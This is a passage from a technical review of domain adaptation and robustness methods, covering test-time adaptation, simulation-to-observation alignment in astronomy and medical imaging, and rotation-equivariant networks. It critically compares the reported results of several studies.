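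Suppose that one feature has the value 1 for ellipticals and 3 for spirals, and that both classes are equally common. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalisation gives −1 and +1, and a border at 0 separates the classes. Now suppose noise multiplies the feature by 1.5 and adds 3, giving 4.5 for ellipticals and 7.5 for spirals. With the stored mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1, the layer outputs 2.5 and 5.5, and the network classifies every galaxy as a spiral. If the layer instead uses the noisy images' mean of 6 and standard deviation of 1.5, it outputs −1 and +1 again, and every prediction is correct.

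Real noise also affects each image differently, and rescaling can't undo that. If each noisy value also had its own random error with a standard deviation of 2, about 23% of the galaxies would still fall on the wrong side of the border after rescaling.

The new statistics are unreliable when few images are available, so Schneider and colleagues mix them with the old ones:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_S + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_T,$$

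and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of new images, and N sets how many images the stored statistics count for. With N = 16 and a single new image, the new mean gets a weight of 1/17.

Schneider and colleagues tested adapting batch-normalisation statistics on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. A standard network, ResNet-50, classified 39.2% of the images correctly with its stored statistics, 48.6% after adapting to eight images at a time, and 50.7% after adapting to all images with the same corruption. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result, 48.7% after adapting to about 32 images. When Schneider and colleagues ignored the stored statistics, they needed about eight images just to match the unadapted network.

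The update helped all 25 networks in one standard software library. It did not help a network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and it made a larger version of that network slightly worse. Broad training data may therefore remove much of the need for the update.

### Entropy minimisation

A second method also adjusts a few weights. In TENT, its best-known version, each batch normalisation layer first takes its statistics from the current batch. Training then changes the scale and offset that the layer applies to each feature, so as to lower the entropy of the predictions,

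$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class c. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, and probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 have 0.38. The method therefore rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right. Unlike the information-maximisation score described earlier, it doesn't reward variety, so a network that confidently gives every image the same label reaches the minimum.

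Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, measured how much each step contributes on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. They tested 75 combinations of corruption and strength, in batches of 200 images. New normalisation statistics alone raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average and TENT by 13.3, so nearly all of the benefit came from the normalisation. TENT gained 28 points on noise and 15 on blur, but only 5 on weather effects such as fog and snow, where the original network was already fairly accurate. In the hardest case, strong impulse noise (random pixels set to extreme values), accuracy rose from 27% to 64% with new statistics and to 67% with TENT.

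New statistics slightly lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 cases and TENT did so in six, all of them mild. On slightly brightened images, for example, TENT lost 1.1 points. A model that adapts continuously can therefore lose a little accuracy on data that hardly needed correcting.

### Small batches, mixed perturbations and long streams

Both methods assume that a batch represents the new data. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify three common situations in which this assumption fails: small batches, batches dominated by a few classes, and batches with several perturbations. They attribute much of the problem to batch normalisation.

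The two-class example shows why. If a batch contains only noisy ellipticals, its mean is 4.5, and subtracting it puts every galaxy on the border. If half of a balanced batch is clean and half is noisy, the values are 1, 3, 4.5 and 7.5, with a mean of 4. Both kinds of clean galaxy fall below the mean and both kinds of noisy galaxy fall above it, so the network would call all the clean ones ellipticals and all the noisy ones spirals.

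Layers that normalise each image separately avoid this problem. Niu and colleagues found them more stable, but entropy minimisation could still make networks with these layers assign every image to one class, especially when the corruption was severe. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a method that adapts to one image at a time and guards against this collapse. It stores one representative of each class and restores the original weights if the network assigns more than a quarter of the representatives to the same class. Because the representatives always cover every class, a long run of similar images can't trigger a false alarm, as it could if the check used the incoming images.

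Several corruptions can also affect the same image. In *BoTTA* (2025), a benchmark for adaptation on small devices, the best method was 79.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 images with one severe corruption and 39.1% accurate with three. Some of that drop must come from the detail lost to the extra corruptions rather than from failed adaptation.

Over a long stream, mistakes can accumulate because each update relies on predictions that earlier updates have distorted. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet pictures whose corruptions slowly change from one kind to another, at three levels of difficulty. In the table, ETA is a version of entropy minimisation that uses only varied images for which the model's predictions are confident.

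| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA, reset at fixed intervals | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA, reset when predictions concentrate | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |

Of ten existing methods, not counting add-ons, four did worse than no adaptation on the easy streams and six did worse on the hard ones. Lim and colleagues' remedy, in the last row, monitors how concentrated the predictions in each batch are in a few classes. When this concentration exceeds its running average, the method restores the original weights in the layers nearest the output. The larger the excess, the more layers it restores. Lim and colleagues chose the method's settings on part of a hard stream, which may have improved its results there.

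Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse, but their stream had only 256 batches, whereas Lim and colleagues followed some runs for about 110,000. The short stream still provides a small test of whether adaptation carries over between perturbations. TENT was 74.4% accurate on a block of images with Gaussian noise and, after 160 batches with other corruptions, 76.4% accurate on a second block with the same noise. Adapting to the other corruptions evidently did not reduce accuracy on the noise, but it may not have improved it either, because the first block's average includes the period when the network had only begun to adapt to noise.

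By contrast, on CIFAR-100-C, which has a hundred classes, adapting to 14 perturbations left a network far worse at handling the fifteenth than if it had never adapted. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for TENT running through 15 corruptions without a reset. Its error rate was 37.2% on the first, Gaussian noise, and 90.4% on the last, JPEG compression, compared with only 41.2% for the unadapted network on the JPEG images.

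### Adapting in small steps

Wang and colleagues' own method takes a perturbation gradually. It needs unlabelled images at intermediate strengths between clean and badly corrupted. At each step, the network labels images from two neighbouring strengths and trains on both sets of pseudo-labels, with the loss

$$(1-\varrho)\,L_{\text{weaker}} + \varrho\,L_{\text{stronger}}.$$

The weight ϱ rises from 0 to 1 before the method moves on to the next pair. The idea is that a network that handles weak noise well will label data with slightly stronger noise mostly correctly, even if its initial labels for the noisiest data would be useless.

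| Method | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| New normalisation statistics | 20.4% | 35.4% |
| TENT without resets | 20.7% | 60.9% |
| Earlier gradual self-training | 28.1% | 33.3% |
| Best competing method (GTTA-MIX) | 15.6% | 28.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 15.5% | 25.8% |

These are averages over the 15 corruptions at the highest strength. On CIFAR-10-C, the new method only ties with GTTA-MIX, which combines self-training with style transfer. The paper lists a 3.0% error on snow, which is probably a misprint for about 13%, since only that figure fits the stated average. The three-point lead on CIFAR-100-C is more convincing. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100-C, the error fell from 73.0% without adaptation to 31.0%, compared with 36.4% for GTTA-MIX.

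The steps lead from weak to strong versions of the same corruption, so these results don't show that adapting to noise helps with blur. They also depend on having the intermediate data. In a separate test on handwritten digits rotated by up to 45°, accuracy was 82% to 84% when the method had only upright and fully rotated digits, and at least 96% with one intermediate set. Wang and colleagues warn that such data may not exist and that the method assumes a smooth change. Dust building up on a mirror over months might provide a suitable sequence, but a sudden detector failure would not.

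## How well does alignment work across simulations, telescopes and real observations?

Adding noise to an image leaves the galaxy itself unchanged, but several things change at once when a model trained on simulations is applied to real observations. Zhao and Ting list five things that may differ from the simulator's assumptions: the physics, the noise, the instrument's response, its calibration and the population of objects. Between two real telescopes, the physics stays the same but the rest can still differ. An alignment loss penalises all of these differences alike, although a difference in population may be what the researchers want to measure.

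### Separating the changes in a toy experiment

*Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) studies the changes one at a time in a toy model of air showers, the cascades of particles that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere. Nine ground stations each record a pulse, and a small neural network estimates the shower's energy from these pulses. The label is the logarithm of the energy and runs from 0 to 1, so the energy varies by a factor of ten.

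The network trained on 40,000 labelled simulated showers. Domain-adversarial alignment then compared 30,000 unlabelled "real" showers with a separate simulated sample, whose energies followed a guess at the true distribution. Kharuk also simulated the "real" showers and could therefore choose how they differed. The table gives the error in the reconstructed energy distribution, measured as the average distance the predicted energies would have to move to match the true distribution. An error of 0.143 corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in energy.

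| What differed | Regular training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse shape (instrument) | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| How fast the signal falls with distance (physics) | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energy distribution (population) | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Physics and population | 0.143 | 0.14 at best |

The error is 0.003 when there is no difference, so alignment removed nearly all of the instrument error and about nine tenths of the physics error.

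It could correct the physics because each shower reaches nine stations at different distances. In Kharuk's formula, the signal at distance r is proportional to $(r/800\text{ m})^{-\beta}$, and only the exponent β differs between the two domains. At 800 metres the exponent has no effect, so the signal there indicates the energy in both domains, and a network that compares the stations can use this. A real error in a simulator may not leave any distance at which the signal is unaffected.

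When only the energies differed, regular training was already as accurate as possible, and alignment pulled the predictions towards the guessed distribution. This added little error because the "real" showers looked just like the labelled ones, so training on the labels kept the predictions from shifting much. When the physics differed as well, the network could shift its predictions for "real" showers without making any errors on labelled ones. Regular training then narrowed the range of predicted energies and alignment widened it, with about the same total error.

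Kharuk's remedy is to reweight the simulated showers after each pass through the data. If the network assigns 30% of the real showers and 10% of the simulated ones to some energy range, each simulated shower in that range counts three times in the alignment loss. When the mean energies of the two samples differed by 0.3, standard alignment had errors of 0.09 to 0.29 and the reweighted version had errors of 0.03 to 0.09. When the guessed distribution was right, standard alignment did better, with errors of 0.008 to 0.030 compared with about 0.05 for the reweighted version. Reweighting can also reinforce a mistake, because the weights come from the predictions they are meant to correct. When the instrument, physics and population all differed, the reweighted error reached about 0.12 in the worst case, compared with 0.07 for regular training. Repeating the whole training with an updated guess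 reduced one such error from 0.113 to 0.045.

The analysis software of the Baikal-GVD neutrino telescope, a working experiment, takes a similar precaution. *From raw data to neutrino candidates* (2026) describes how it uses a separate simulated sample only for alignment. This is meant to make the domain classifier pick up errors in the detector model rather than differences in the underlying physics.

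### Weighing galaxy clusters

Ntampaka, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Adaptable*, tested adaptation between two independent simulations of galaxy clusters, with the second standing in for real observations. A cluster holds hundreds to thousands of galaxies, hot gas that emits X-rays, and dark matter. Astronomers count clusters by mass to learn how much matter the universe contains and how clumpy it is. No observation gives a cluster's mass definitively, so a network has to learn to estimate it from simulations.

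| | Training: Magneticum | Test: IllustrisTNG300 |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 1,148 | 329, seen from up to three directions |
| Lowest cluster mass (in solar masses, divided by h ≈ 0.7) | 10^13.6 | 10^13.4 |
| Simulated X-ray telescope | Perfectly sharp, no background | Field of view and response of NASA's Chandra |
| Mass of one gas particle (same unit) | 1.4 × 10^8 | 7.6 × 10^6 |
| Share of matter in the universe | 27.2% | 30.9% |

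The simulations also model differently how stars and black holes heat the surrounding gas. Magneticum clusters have flatter gas profiles near the centre, and their outskirts vary more between clusters. Ntampaka and colleagues suspect that the heating models cause both differences. They chose simulations that differ in ways a user might miss without careful checks.

Each network received a cluster's temperature, its total gas mass and the gas mass in seven shells around the centre. The plain network trained on 1,041 Magneticum clusters, with the other 107 held back for validation.

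The scatter-augmented network trained on 4,200 altered copies of the same clusters. In each copy, the researchers shifted the temperature and gas mass by up to two standard deviations towards or away from their usual relation to cluster mass. They hoped the wider range would include the other simulation's clusters.

The adapted network compresses its inputs into a three-dimensional latent space. One branch reconstructs the inputs from these three numbers, which requires no labels, so it trains on clusters from both simulations. Another branch predicts the mass from the same three numbers and trains only on Magneticum labels. Training alternates between the branches. Unlike in MMD or domain-adversarial training, the loss does not measure the distance between the domains. The idea is that learning to describe both sets of clusters with the same three numbers will also bring them together in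 the latent space.

The benchmark was a traditional formula in which the logarithm of the cluster mass is roughly a linear function of the logarithm of Y_X, the gas mass multiplied by the temperature. In the table below, scatter is the spread of the errors in estimated mass, and bias is the typical error in the logarithm of the mass, in dex. A bias of −0.02 dex means the estimated masses are about 4.5% too low, and −0.03 dex means they are about 6.7% too low.

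| Method | Scatter, Magneticum | Bias, Magneticum | Scatter, IllustrisTNG | Bias, IllustrisTNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y_X formula, fitted to each simulation | 7.38% | 0 by construction | 5.39% | 0 by construction |
| Plain network | 6.10% | 0.00 | 7.45% | −0.02 |
| Scatter-augmented network | 7.83% | −0.01 | 8.39% | −0.02 |
| Adapted network | 7.67% | −0.01 | 7.59% | −0.03 |

The plain network had 17% less scatter than the formula on the simulation it was trained on, but 38% more on the other simulation. Neither remedy improved on the plain network's scatter or bias on that second simulation.

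The comparison unfairly favours the formula, because the researchers fitted it to the true masses of the IllustrisTNG clusters, and none of the networks were trained on those masses. When they used the fit from Magneticum instead, the formula's estimates were too high, by an amount that depended on the mass. The table therefore shows that calibrating on the target helps, but not that a simple formula transfers better than a network.

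Ntampaka and colleagues credit the adapted network with "truth in advertising", because its scatter was almost the same in both simulations. A user who could check it only on Magneticum would have had a good idea of its scatter elsewhere. But the IllustrisTNG clusters were apparently easier to weigh, since the formula's scatter fell by more than a quarter. The adapted network's scatter went from 4% larger than the formula's to 41% larger. The network may therefore have lost accuracy on IllustrisTNG, with the easier clusters offsetting the loss. The check on Magneticum also gave little indication of the larger bias.

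The augmentation may have failed because it didn't change the shape of the gas profiles, which also differs between the two simulations. The researchers made each copy by multiplying a profile by a single factor to match the new gas mass.

For real clusters, astronomers could correct a steady bias with weak lensing, which estimates mass from how a cluster's gravity distorts the images of galaxies behind it. Ntampaka and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when a network estimates the properties of the universe, because there is only one universe to calibrate on and its true properties are what the network is supposed to find.

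### Overlapping latent spaces and wrong answers

Domain adaptation brought clusters from the Magneticum and IllustrisTNG simulations into nearly the same regions of a two-dimensional map of the network's latent vectors, but the mass estimates were still biased. Ntampaka and colleagues conclude that overlap is unlikely to be a sufficient test of accuracy on new data. The evidence for overlap is only visual, and they warn against reading too much into the details of such maps. Still, their conclusion agrees with the theory, which allows two distributions to match even when the labels do not.

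A plausible cause is that the same gas properties imply different masses in the two simulations. Reconstructing the gas would then place two clusters with the same gas properties at the same latent point even if one is heavier, and without IllustrisTNG labels the network couldn't learn the difference. This can't be the whole explanation, because the formula carried over from Magneticum gave masses too high, while the networks gave masses too low.

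Overlap isn't necessary for accuracy either. Kharuk trained a simple classifier to recognise a shower's domain from its latent vector. When the physics differed, this classifier was 83% accurate after the network's regular training and 94% after successful alignment. The network had learned to measure how fast the signal falls with distance, which it needed to correct the energy, and this also revealed the domain. The loss of the domain classifier used during training didn't show whether the alignment had worked, since it settled at the value for pure guessing in both cases.

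Kharuk found that agreement between repeated runs was a better guide to choosing the alignment strength. At each strength, Kharuk trained five networks from different random starting weights and measured how much their predicted energy distributions differed. Very weak alignment gives similar but wrong predictions, so the rule is to exclude that range and use the strength where the predictions differ least. In every case studied, this gave an error within 25% of the best. So far the evidence comes only from this toy experiment.

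### From simulated galaxies to Sloan photographs

*From Simulations to Surveys* (Brauer, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more favourable result on real data. The researchers trained networks to classify galaxies as elliptical, spiral or irregular, using 3,232 galaxies from the TNG50 simulation, expanded to 25,856 images by flips and rotations. They then tested the networks on 6,416 photographs from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. Galaxy Zoo volunteers had classified the real galaxies by eye, and the researchers kept only those with clear votes.

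The alignment loss combined a distance between the two sets of latent vectors with a penalty on the simulated galaxies that were furthest from any real one. Domain-adversarial training served as a comparison. In the table, accuracy is the share of Sloan galaxies classified correctly. The F1 score of a class is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of galaxies assigned to the class that belong there) and R is recall (the share of galaxies in the class that are classified correctly). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

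| Training | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 46.8% | 0.298 |
| Domain-adversarial | 86.5% | not given |
| Best distance-based alignment | 87.3% | 0.626 |

The 40-point gain is about twice the 19 points that the same kind of transfer gained for merging galaxies in *DeepMerge II*. The larger gain did coincide with greater overlap between the two domains. A classifier trained to tell them apart by their latent vectors had an area under the ROC curve of 1.00 before alignment and about 0.51 after it, where 0.5 is chance.

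A macro-F1 of 0.626 alongside 87% accuracy suggests that the network classified common galaxy types well but rare irregular galaxies badly, and Brauer and colleagues say that class is a priority for further work. They quote the best result "at peak performance", in the 197th pass through the data, which suggests they chose it by its accuracy on labelled Sloan galaxies. Regular training was unstable and stopped early. Selecting only clear cases also excludes the galaxies most likely to fall between classes. These choices could account for part of the gain, though probably not most of it.

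### Quasars in J-PAS, with some target labels

López-Cano, Abramo and colleagues (2026), in *J-PAS*, also applied adaptation to real observations, but used labels from the target. J-PAS is a Spanish-led sky survey that photographs each object through 54 narrow colour filters. The task was to separate stars, galaxies, nearby quasars and distant quasars. (A quasar is the bright centre of a galaxy whose black hole is swallowing gas.)

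The source data were about 1.5 million mock J-PAS observations, made by taking real spectra from another instrument, DESI, calculating what J-PAS would record and adding noise. The target data were 52,020 real J-PAS objects with labels from DESI. Because the mocks come from real spectra, the classes are about equally common in both domains, and most of the remaining shift comes from the instrument and its calibration.

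They first trained a network on the mocks. They then froze its output layers and retrained the layers that produce the latent vectors on about 15,000 labelled J-PAS objects, so that each object would land in the right region. They used a similar number of labelled objects to choose the settings. This is supervised retraining with no alignment loss. The table shows results on objects kept out of training. Precision, recall and F1 are averages over the four classes, and calibration error is the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy.

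| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks | Mocks | 93.4% | 0.747 | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.047 |
| Mocks | J-PAS | 91.7% | 0.697 | 0.865 | 0.729 | 0.045 |
| J-PAS labels only | J-PAS | 95.0% | 0.755 | 0.853 | 0.792 | 0.054 |
| Mocks, then J-PAS labels | J-PAS | 95.2% | 0.778 | 0.894 | 0.824 | 0.048 |

Adaptation raised macro-F1 by 0.095 over the network trained on mocks, but the J-PAS labels alone would have given 0.063 of that. The mocks helped most with distant quasars, which make up less than 2% of the objects. Their F1 score was 0.37 with mocks alone, 0.55 with J-PAS labels alone and 0.66 with both. Before adaptation, the network mistook 9.2% of real stars for distant quasars, which would waste a lot of telescope time in follow-up observations. After adaptation, it mistook about 0.9%, but it also found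 about 6% fewer of the true distant quasars.

López-Cano and colleagues write that adaptation yields better-calibrated lists of candidates, but the overall calibration error rose slightly, from 0.045 to 0.048. They didn't test alignment without labels, so the study can't show how much of the improvement depended on the labels.

### New objects for the Roman telescope

Gandhi, Mahabal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly*, prepared a classifier for NASA's Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope before its launch. The telescope will look for transients, such as exploding stars, by subtracting an older image of the same patch of sky from a new one. Most of the resulting detections are false, with almost 400 false detections for every real one in the simulated images.

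Both domains were simulated. The source data contained artificial transients that the researchers had inserted into the images. The target data contained transients from OpenUniverse2024, a large public simulation. These leave different traces after image subtraction. One network trained on 200,000 labelled source detections. The other used domain-adversarial alignment and trained on 100,000 labelled source detections and 100,000 unlabelled target detections.

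The network gives each detection a score between 0 and 1 and accepts those above a threshold as real. In the next table, precision is the share of accepted detections that are real, and recall is the share of real transients that the network accepts. The study reports results for a threshold of 0.5 and for the threshold that gives the highest F1 score.

| Training | Threshold | Source precision | Source recall | Target precision | Target recall |
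|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.5 | 91% | 56% | 35% | 54% |
| Aligned | 0.5 | 84% | 59% | 27% | 85% |
| Regular | Best F1 | 91% | 56% | 36% | 54% |
| Aligned | Best F1 | 89% | 60% | 49% | 72% |

At a threshold of 0.5, alignment found many more transients but lowered precision in both domains. The target test set contained 177 real transients, which implies that the regular network found about 96 with some 180 false alarms, and the aligned network about 150 with some 400. The target F1 score hardly changed (0.42 and 0.41). At the best threshold, both target scores improved, and F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.58. Alignment therefore improved how the scores ranked detections, but also shifted them upwards, so 0.5 was no longer a sensible threshold. Choosing a better one for a new telescope would require some labels.

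Different class proportions in the source and target may explain the false alarms. About 4.6% of the labelled source detections used in alignment were real, compared with 0.4% of the target detections. Under perfect alignment, a network that classified the source correctly would also label 4.6% of the target detections as real, and at least nine out of ten of those would be false. The actual alignment was looser, but the network did accept too many target detections, as expected.

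Gandhi and colleagues take domain classifier accuracy close to 50% as a sign of success. With so few real transients, that accuracy is weak evidence of how well they are aligned. The classifier would reach just 52% accuracy even if the two kinds of transient were completely separate in latent space and only the spurious detections overlapped.

Roman launched on 30 August 2026, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Releases First Images From Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope* (2026), so researchers can now start testing the method on real images.

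### Brain scans from different studies

Medical imaging has the same mixture of changes. The large study by Xiong and colleagues directly compares networks with and without alignment. One task was to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people in brain scans from three phases of ADNI, a long-running American project. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two groups, on the target phase. Xiong and colleagues used target labels to pick the best version of every network, so these figures are upper limits.

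| Source → target | Regular | MMD | Domain-adversarial | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 → 2 | 88.2% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Phase 1 → 3 | 90.2% | 87.3% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Phase 2 → 1 | 85.5% | 86.9% | 84.9% | 91.0% |
| Phase 2 → 3 | 88.1% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.2% |

Across the four transfers, MMD made no difference on average and domain-adversarial training gained 1.4 points, less than the typical variation between repeated runs. When the researchers instead picked each network by its loss on source data, as a hospital without target labels might, the averages were 80.9% for regular training, 81.1% for MMD and 80.6% for domain-adversarial training. The regular networks were already close to those trained on target labels, so alignment had little room to improve them.

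Larger shifts leave more room for improvement. *M3DA* (2025) compares adaptation methods for outlining structures in the body across eight shifts in three-dimensional scans, including changes in scanner settings and scan type. On average, the best method closed 62% of the gap between an unadapted network and the best achievable result.

### What changed, and whether adaptation helped

| Case | What changed | Did adaptation help? |
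|---|---|---|
| Air showers, pulse shape | Instrument | Yes, almost completely |
| Air showers, fall with distance | Physics, with a common point left | Yes, mostly |
| Air showers, energies | Population | No, it did slight harm |
| Air showers, physics and energies | Physics and population | Not without reweighting |
| Galaxy clusters | Physics, instrument and population | No |
| TNG50 to Sloan | Physics, instrument, population and source of labels | Yes, but probably little for the rare class |
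| J-PAS | Mainly instrument and calibration | Yes, using target labels and no alignment loss |
| Roman | Type of transient, subtraction errors, share of real detections | Better ranking, but more false alarms at a fixed threshold |
| Brain scans (ADNI) | Scanners and patients | Hardly |

Adaptation worked best when the instrument changed and the population stayed similar. The Sloan result is the main exception, since nearly everything changed and accuracy still rose by 40 points. Its three broad classes probably made the task easier. A simulator that gets a spiral galaxy's gas slightly wrong still produces a recognisable spiral, whereas an error of a few percent in the gas can bias a cluster's estimated mass. Ntampaka and colleagues also consider adaptation harder for estimating quantities than for classifying objects.

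## Can a different architecture replace alignment, or add to it?

Almost every method so far trains or updates a network on examples of the new data. Before training, a designer can also restrict what a network can learn, which could protect it against faults nobody has recorded yet. In astronomy, the best-tested restriction is rotation symmetry. Telescopes record galaxies at arbitrary angles, so rotating an image should not change the predicted class.

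### Sharing filters across rotations

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Because it uses the same filters everywhere, shifting a galaxy only shifts the responses, but rotating the galaxy changes them in a more complicated way. Group convolution extends this reuse to rotations by applying every filter in several orientations.

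Suppose a two-by-two patch of pixels has 3 at the top left, 1 at the top right and 0 in both bottom pixels. A filter that subtracts the top-right pixel from the top-left one gives 3 − 1 = 2. When the filter is turned 90° clockwise, it subtracts the bottom-right pixel from the top-right one and gives 1. Two more turns give 0 and −3. The second row of the table gives the responses after the patch itself is turned 90° clockwise.

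| | Filter at 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Rotated patch | −3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With only the unrotated filter, the response would change from 2 to −3. Using all four orientations gives the same four numbers shifted by one place, a predictable change called equivariance. The largest of the four is 2 in both cases, so the pooled feature is invariant, meaning that it doesn't change.

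Pooling straight after the first layer would discard too much, because later layers need to know how the orientations of neighbouring edges fit together. They therefore keep the orientations separate and combine them by a rule that Pandya and colleagues give in *SIDDA*:

$$f_{\text{out}}(g) = \sum_{h} K(h^{-1}g)\, f(h).$$

In the example, g and h are rotations, f(h) is the response at rotation h, and K contains the learned weights. The expression h⁻¹g is the turn from h to g, so each weight depends only on the angle between two orientations. Suppose the responses are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the weights for turns of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° are 1, ½, 0 and 0. The outputs are then 2, 2, ½ and 0. If the responses move along one place to 0, 2, 1 and 0, the outputs also move along one place, to 0, 2, 2 and ½. The network pools over orientations only after the last such layer.

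The group C₄ contains the four rotations in this example. D₄ adds their mirror images, for a total of eight transformations, and D₁₆ has 32. Rotations of 90° map the pixel grid exactly onto itself, but smaller rotations require interpolation between pixels.

### Why a rotation symmetry might help against noise

It isn't obvious why a rotation-equivariant network should help with noise, since noise doesn't rotate a galaxy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that researchers build equivariant networks to handle a particular transformation, which they can't do when they don't know the transformation behind a natural change.

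Pandya and colleagues argue that the symmetry rules out many fragile features. A network that must treat all orientations alike can't rely on a pattern that happens to occur at one angle in the training images. They compare this with the advantage of convolutional networks over older designs that learn separate weights for every position.

Symmetry could also suppress noise directly. Suppose a network averages a filter over four rotations and applies it to a round galaxy. The galaxy looks the same after each turn, so averaging doesn't change the filter's response to it. The noise in the response is proportional to the filter's length, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If the rotated copies don't overlap, the averaged filter is half as long, so the noise is halved. An ordinary network could learn the same averaged filter, but nothing forces it to. Taking the largest response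 instead of the average doesn't guarantee this reduction in noise.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) offer a more formal argument in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*. They show that a rotation-equivariant network's output is equally sensitive to small changes in an image and in its rotated copies, but a network could satisfy this by being equally fragile at every angle. They also split a perturbation into a part that acts like a small rotation and a remainder, and conclude that the remainder causes most of the change in the network's gradients. Random noise is almost all remainder, because a small rotation moves an image of 30,000 numbers in only one direction, and that direction contains on average one part in 30,000 of the noise's squared length. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect equivariance to protect against noise.

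Their tests of small networks on CIFAR-10 images with both a natural corruption and an adversarial perturbation also gave mixed results. At the weakest attack strength, the ordinary network averaged 7.3% accuracy. A design whose first layer had ordinary and rotation-equivariant filters side by side reached 13.6%, but three other equivariant designs scored about 3%. These figures are weak evidence of how the designs handle natural corruption alone, because the attacks caused most of the errors.

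A network with built-in symmetry can also use other defences. *Surrogate Modeling of 3D Rayleigh-Benard Convection with Equivariant Autoencoders* (2025) tests a D₄-equivariant network that compresses and reconstructs simulations of a fluid heated from below. Its reconstructions worsened gradually as Gaussian noise increased. Training the network to map clean and noisy versions of the same state to similar latent vectors reduced the error at every noise level tested.

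### Noisy and damaged images of real galaxies

Pandya and colleagues (2023) trained ten equivariant networks and one ordinary network on images of real galaxies from the DESI Imaging Surveys. The dataset contains 17,736 galaxies in ten classes, and they kept 3,542 galaxies for testing. All the networks had 11 convolutional blocks and trained on randomly rotated images, so the ordinary network could also learn that orientation doesn't matter. None trained on images with added noise. The table compares the ordinary network with the best equivariant one.

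| Added Poisson noise | Ordinary network | Best equivariant network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.84% | 95.22% (D₁₆) |
| 25% | 81.93% | 95.00% (D₁₆) |
| 50% | 66.43% | 89.67% (D₁₆) |
| 75% | 16.12% | 65.47% (D₄) |

The 95.22% clean accuracy used here for the D₁₆ network comes from the paper's results section. The abstract gives 95.52%, but the difference is too small to matter.

The equivariant network led the ordinary one by 10 points on clean images and by 23 at 50% noise. Noise lowered its accuracy by less than 6 points and the ordinary network's by 18, so it was both more accurate and more robust. The 49-point lead at 75% noise is less certain. D₄ was the best of the equivariant networks on those same test images, which favours it in the comparison. The quoted uncertainties, all below 0.3 points, come from resampling the test images and don't include variation from retraining the networks.

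Networks with larger symmetry groups generally did better with up to 50% noise, but no longer had a clear advantage at 75%. Pandya and colleagues suggest that strong noise breaks the symmetry the larger groups rely on. This is doubtful, because equivariance doesn't require any single image to be symmetric. A noisy galaxy image rotated by 90° is an equally plausible noisy image of the same class. Interpolation might be the cause instead, because D₁₆ includes rotations of 22.5°, which a pixel grid can't represent exactly, and noise that varies between pixels is particularly hard to interpolate.

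Another result suggests that symmetry isn't the whole explanation. The group C₁ contains only the rotation by 0°, so a C₁ network has no rotation symmetry, yet it beat the ordinary network on clean images and at 25% noise. Pandya and colleagues credit the equivariance constraint, "however minimal", but a group convolution over C₁ is mathematically an ordinary convolution. The gain must therefore come from something else, such as the number of filters or how the software sets the starting weights, and the larger groups may have had the same advantage.

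The same study used one-pixel attacks to imitate telescope faults. The table gives the share of test images whose predicted class the attack changed. The researchers lacked the computing power to attack D₁₆.

| Rotations only | Flipped | Rotations and reflections | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ (same as the ordinary network) | 3.60% | D₁ | 2.20% |
| C₂ | 1.90% | D₂ | 1.75% |
| C₄ | 1.90% | D₄ | 2.05% |
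| C₈ | 2.35% | D₈ | 2.31% |
| C₁₆ | 3.15% | D₁₆ | not tested |

Symmetry roughly halved the rate at best. The difference between 3.60% and 1.75% (about 128 images versus 62) is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, but the difference between the ordinary network and C₁₆ could be. More symmetry therefore helped against moderate noise but not against single-pixel changes, which supports treating the two as separate problems.

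Latent distances did not track robustness in either C₁₆ or D₂. Attacked images moved about twice as far in the latent space of C₁₆ as in that of the ordinary network, although C₁₆ was hardly more robust.

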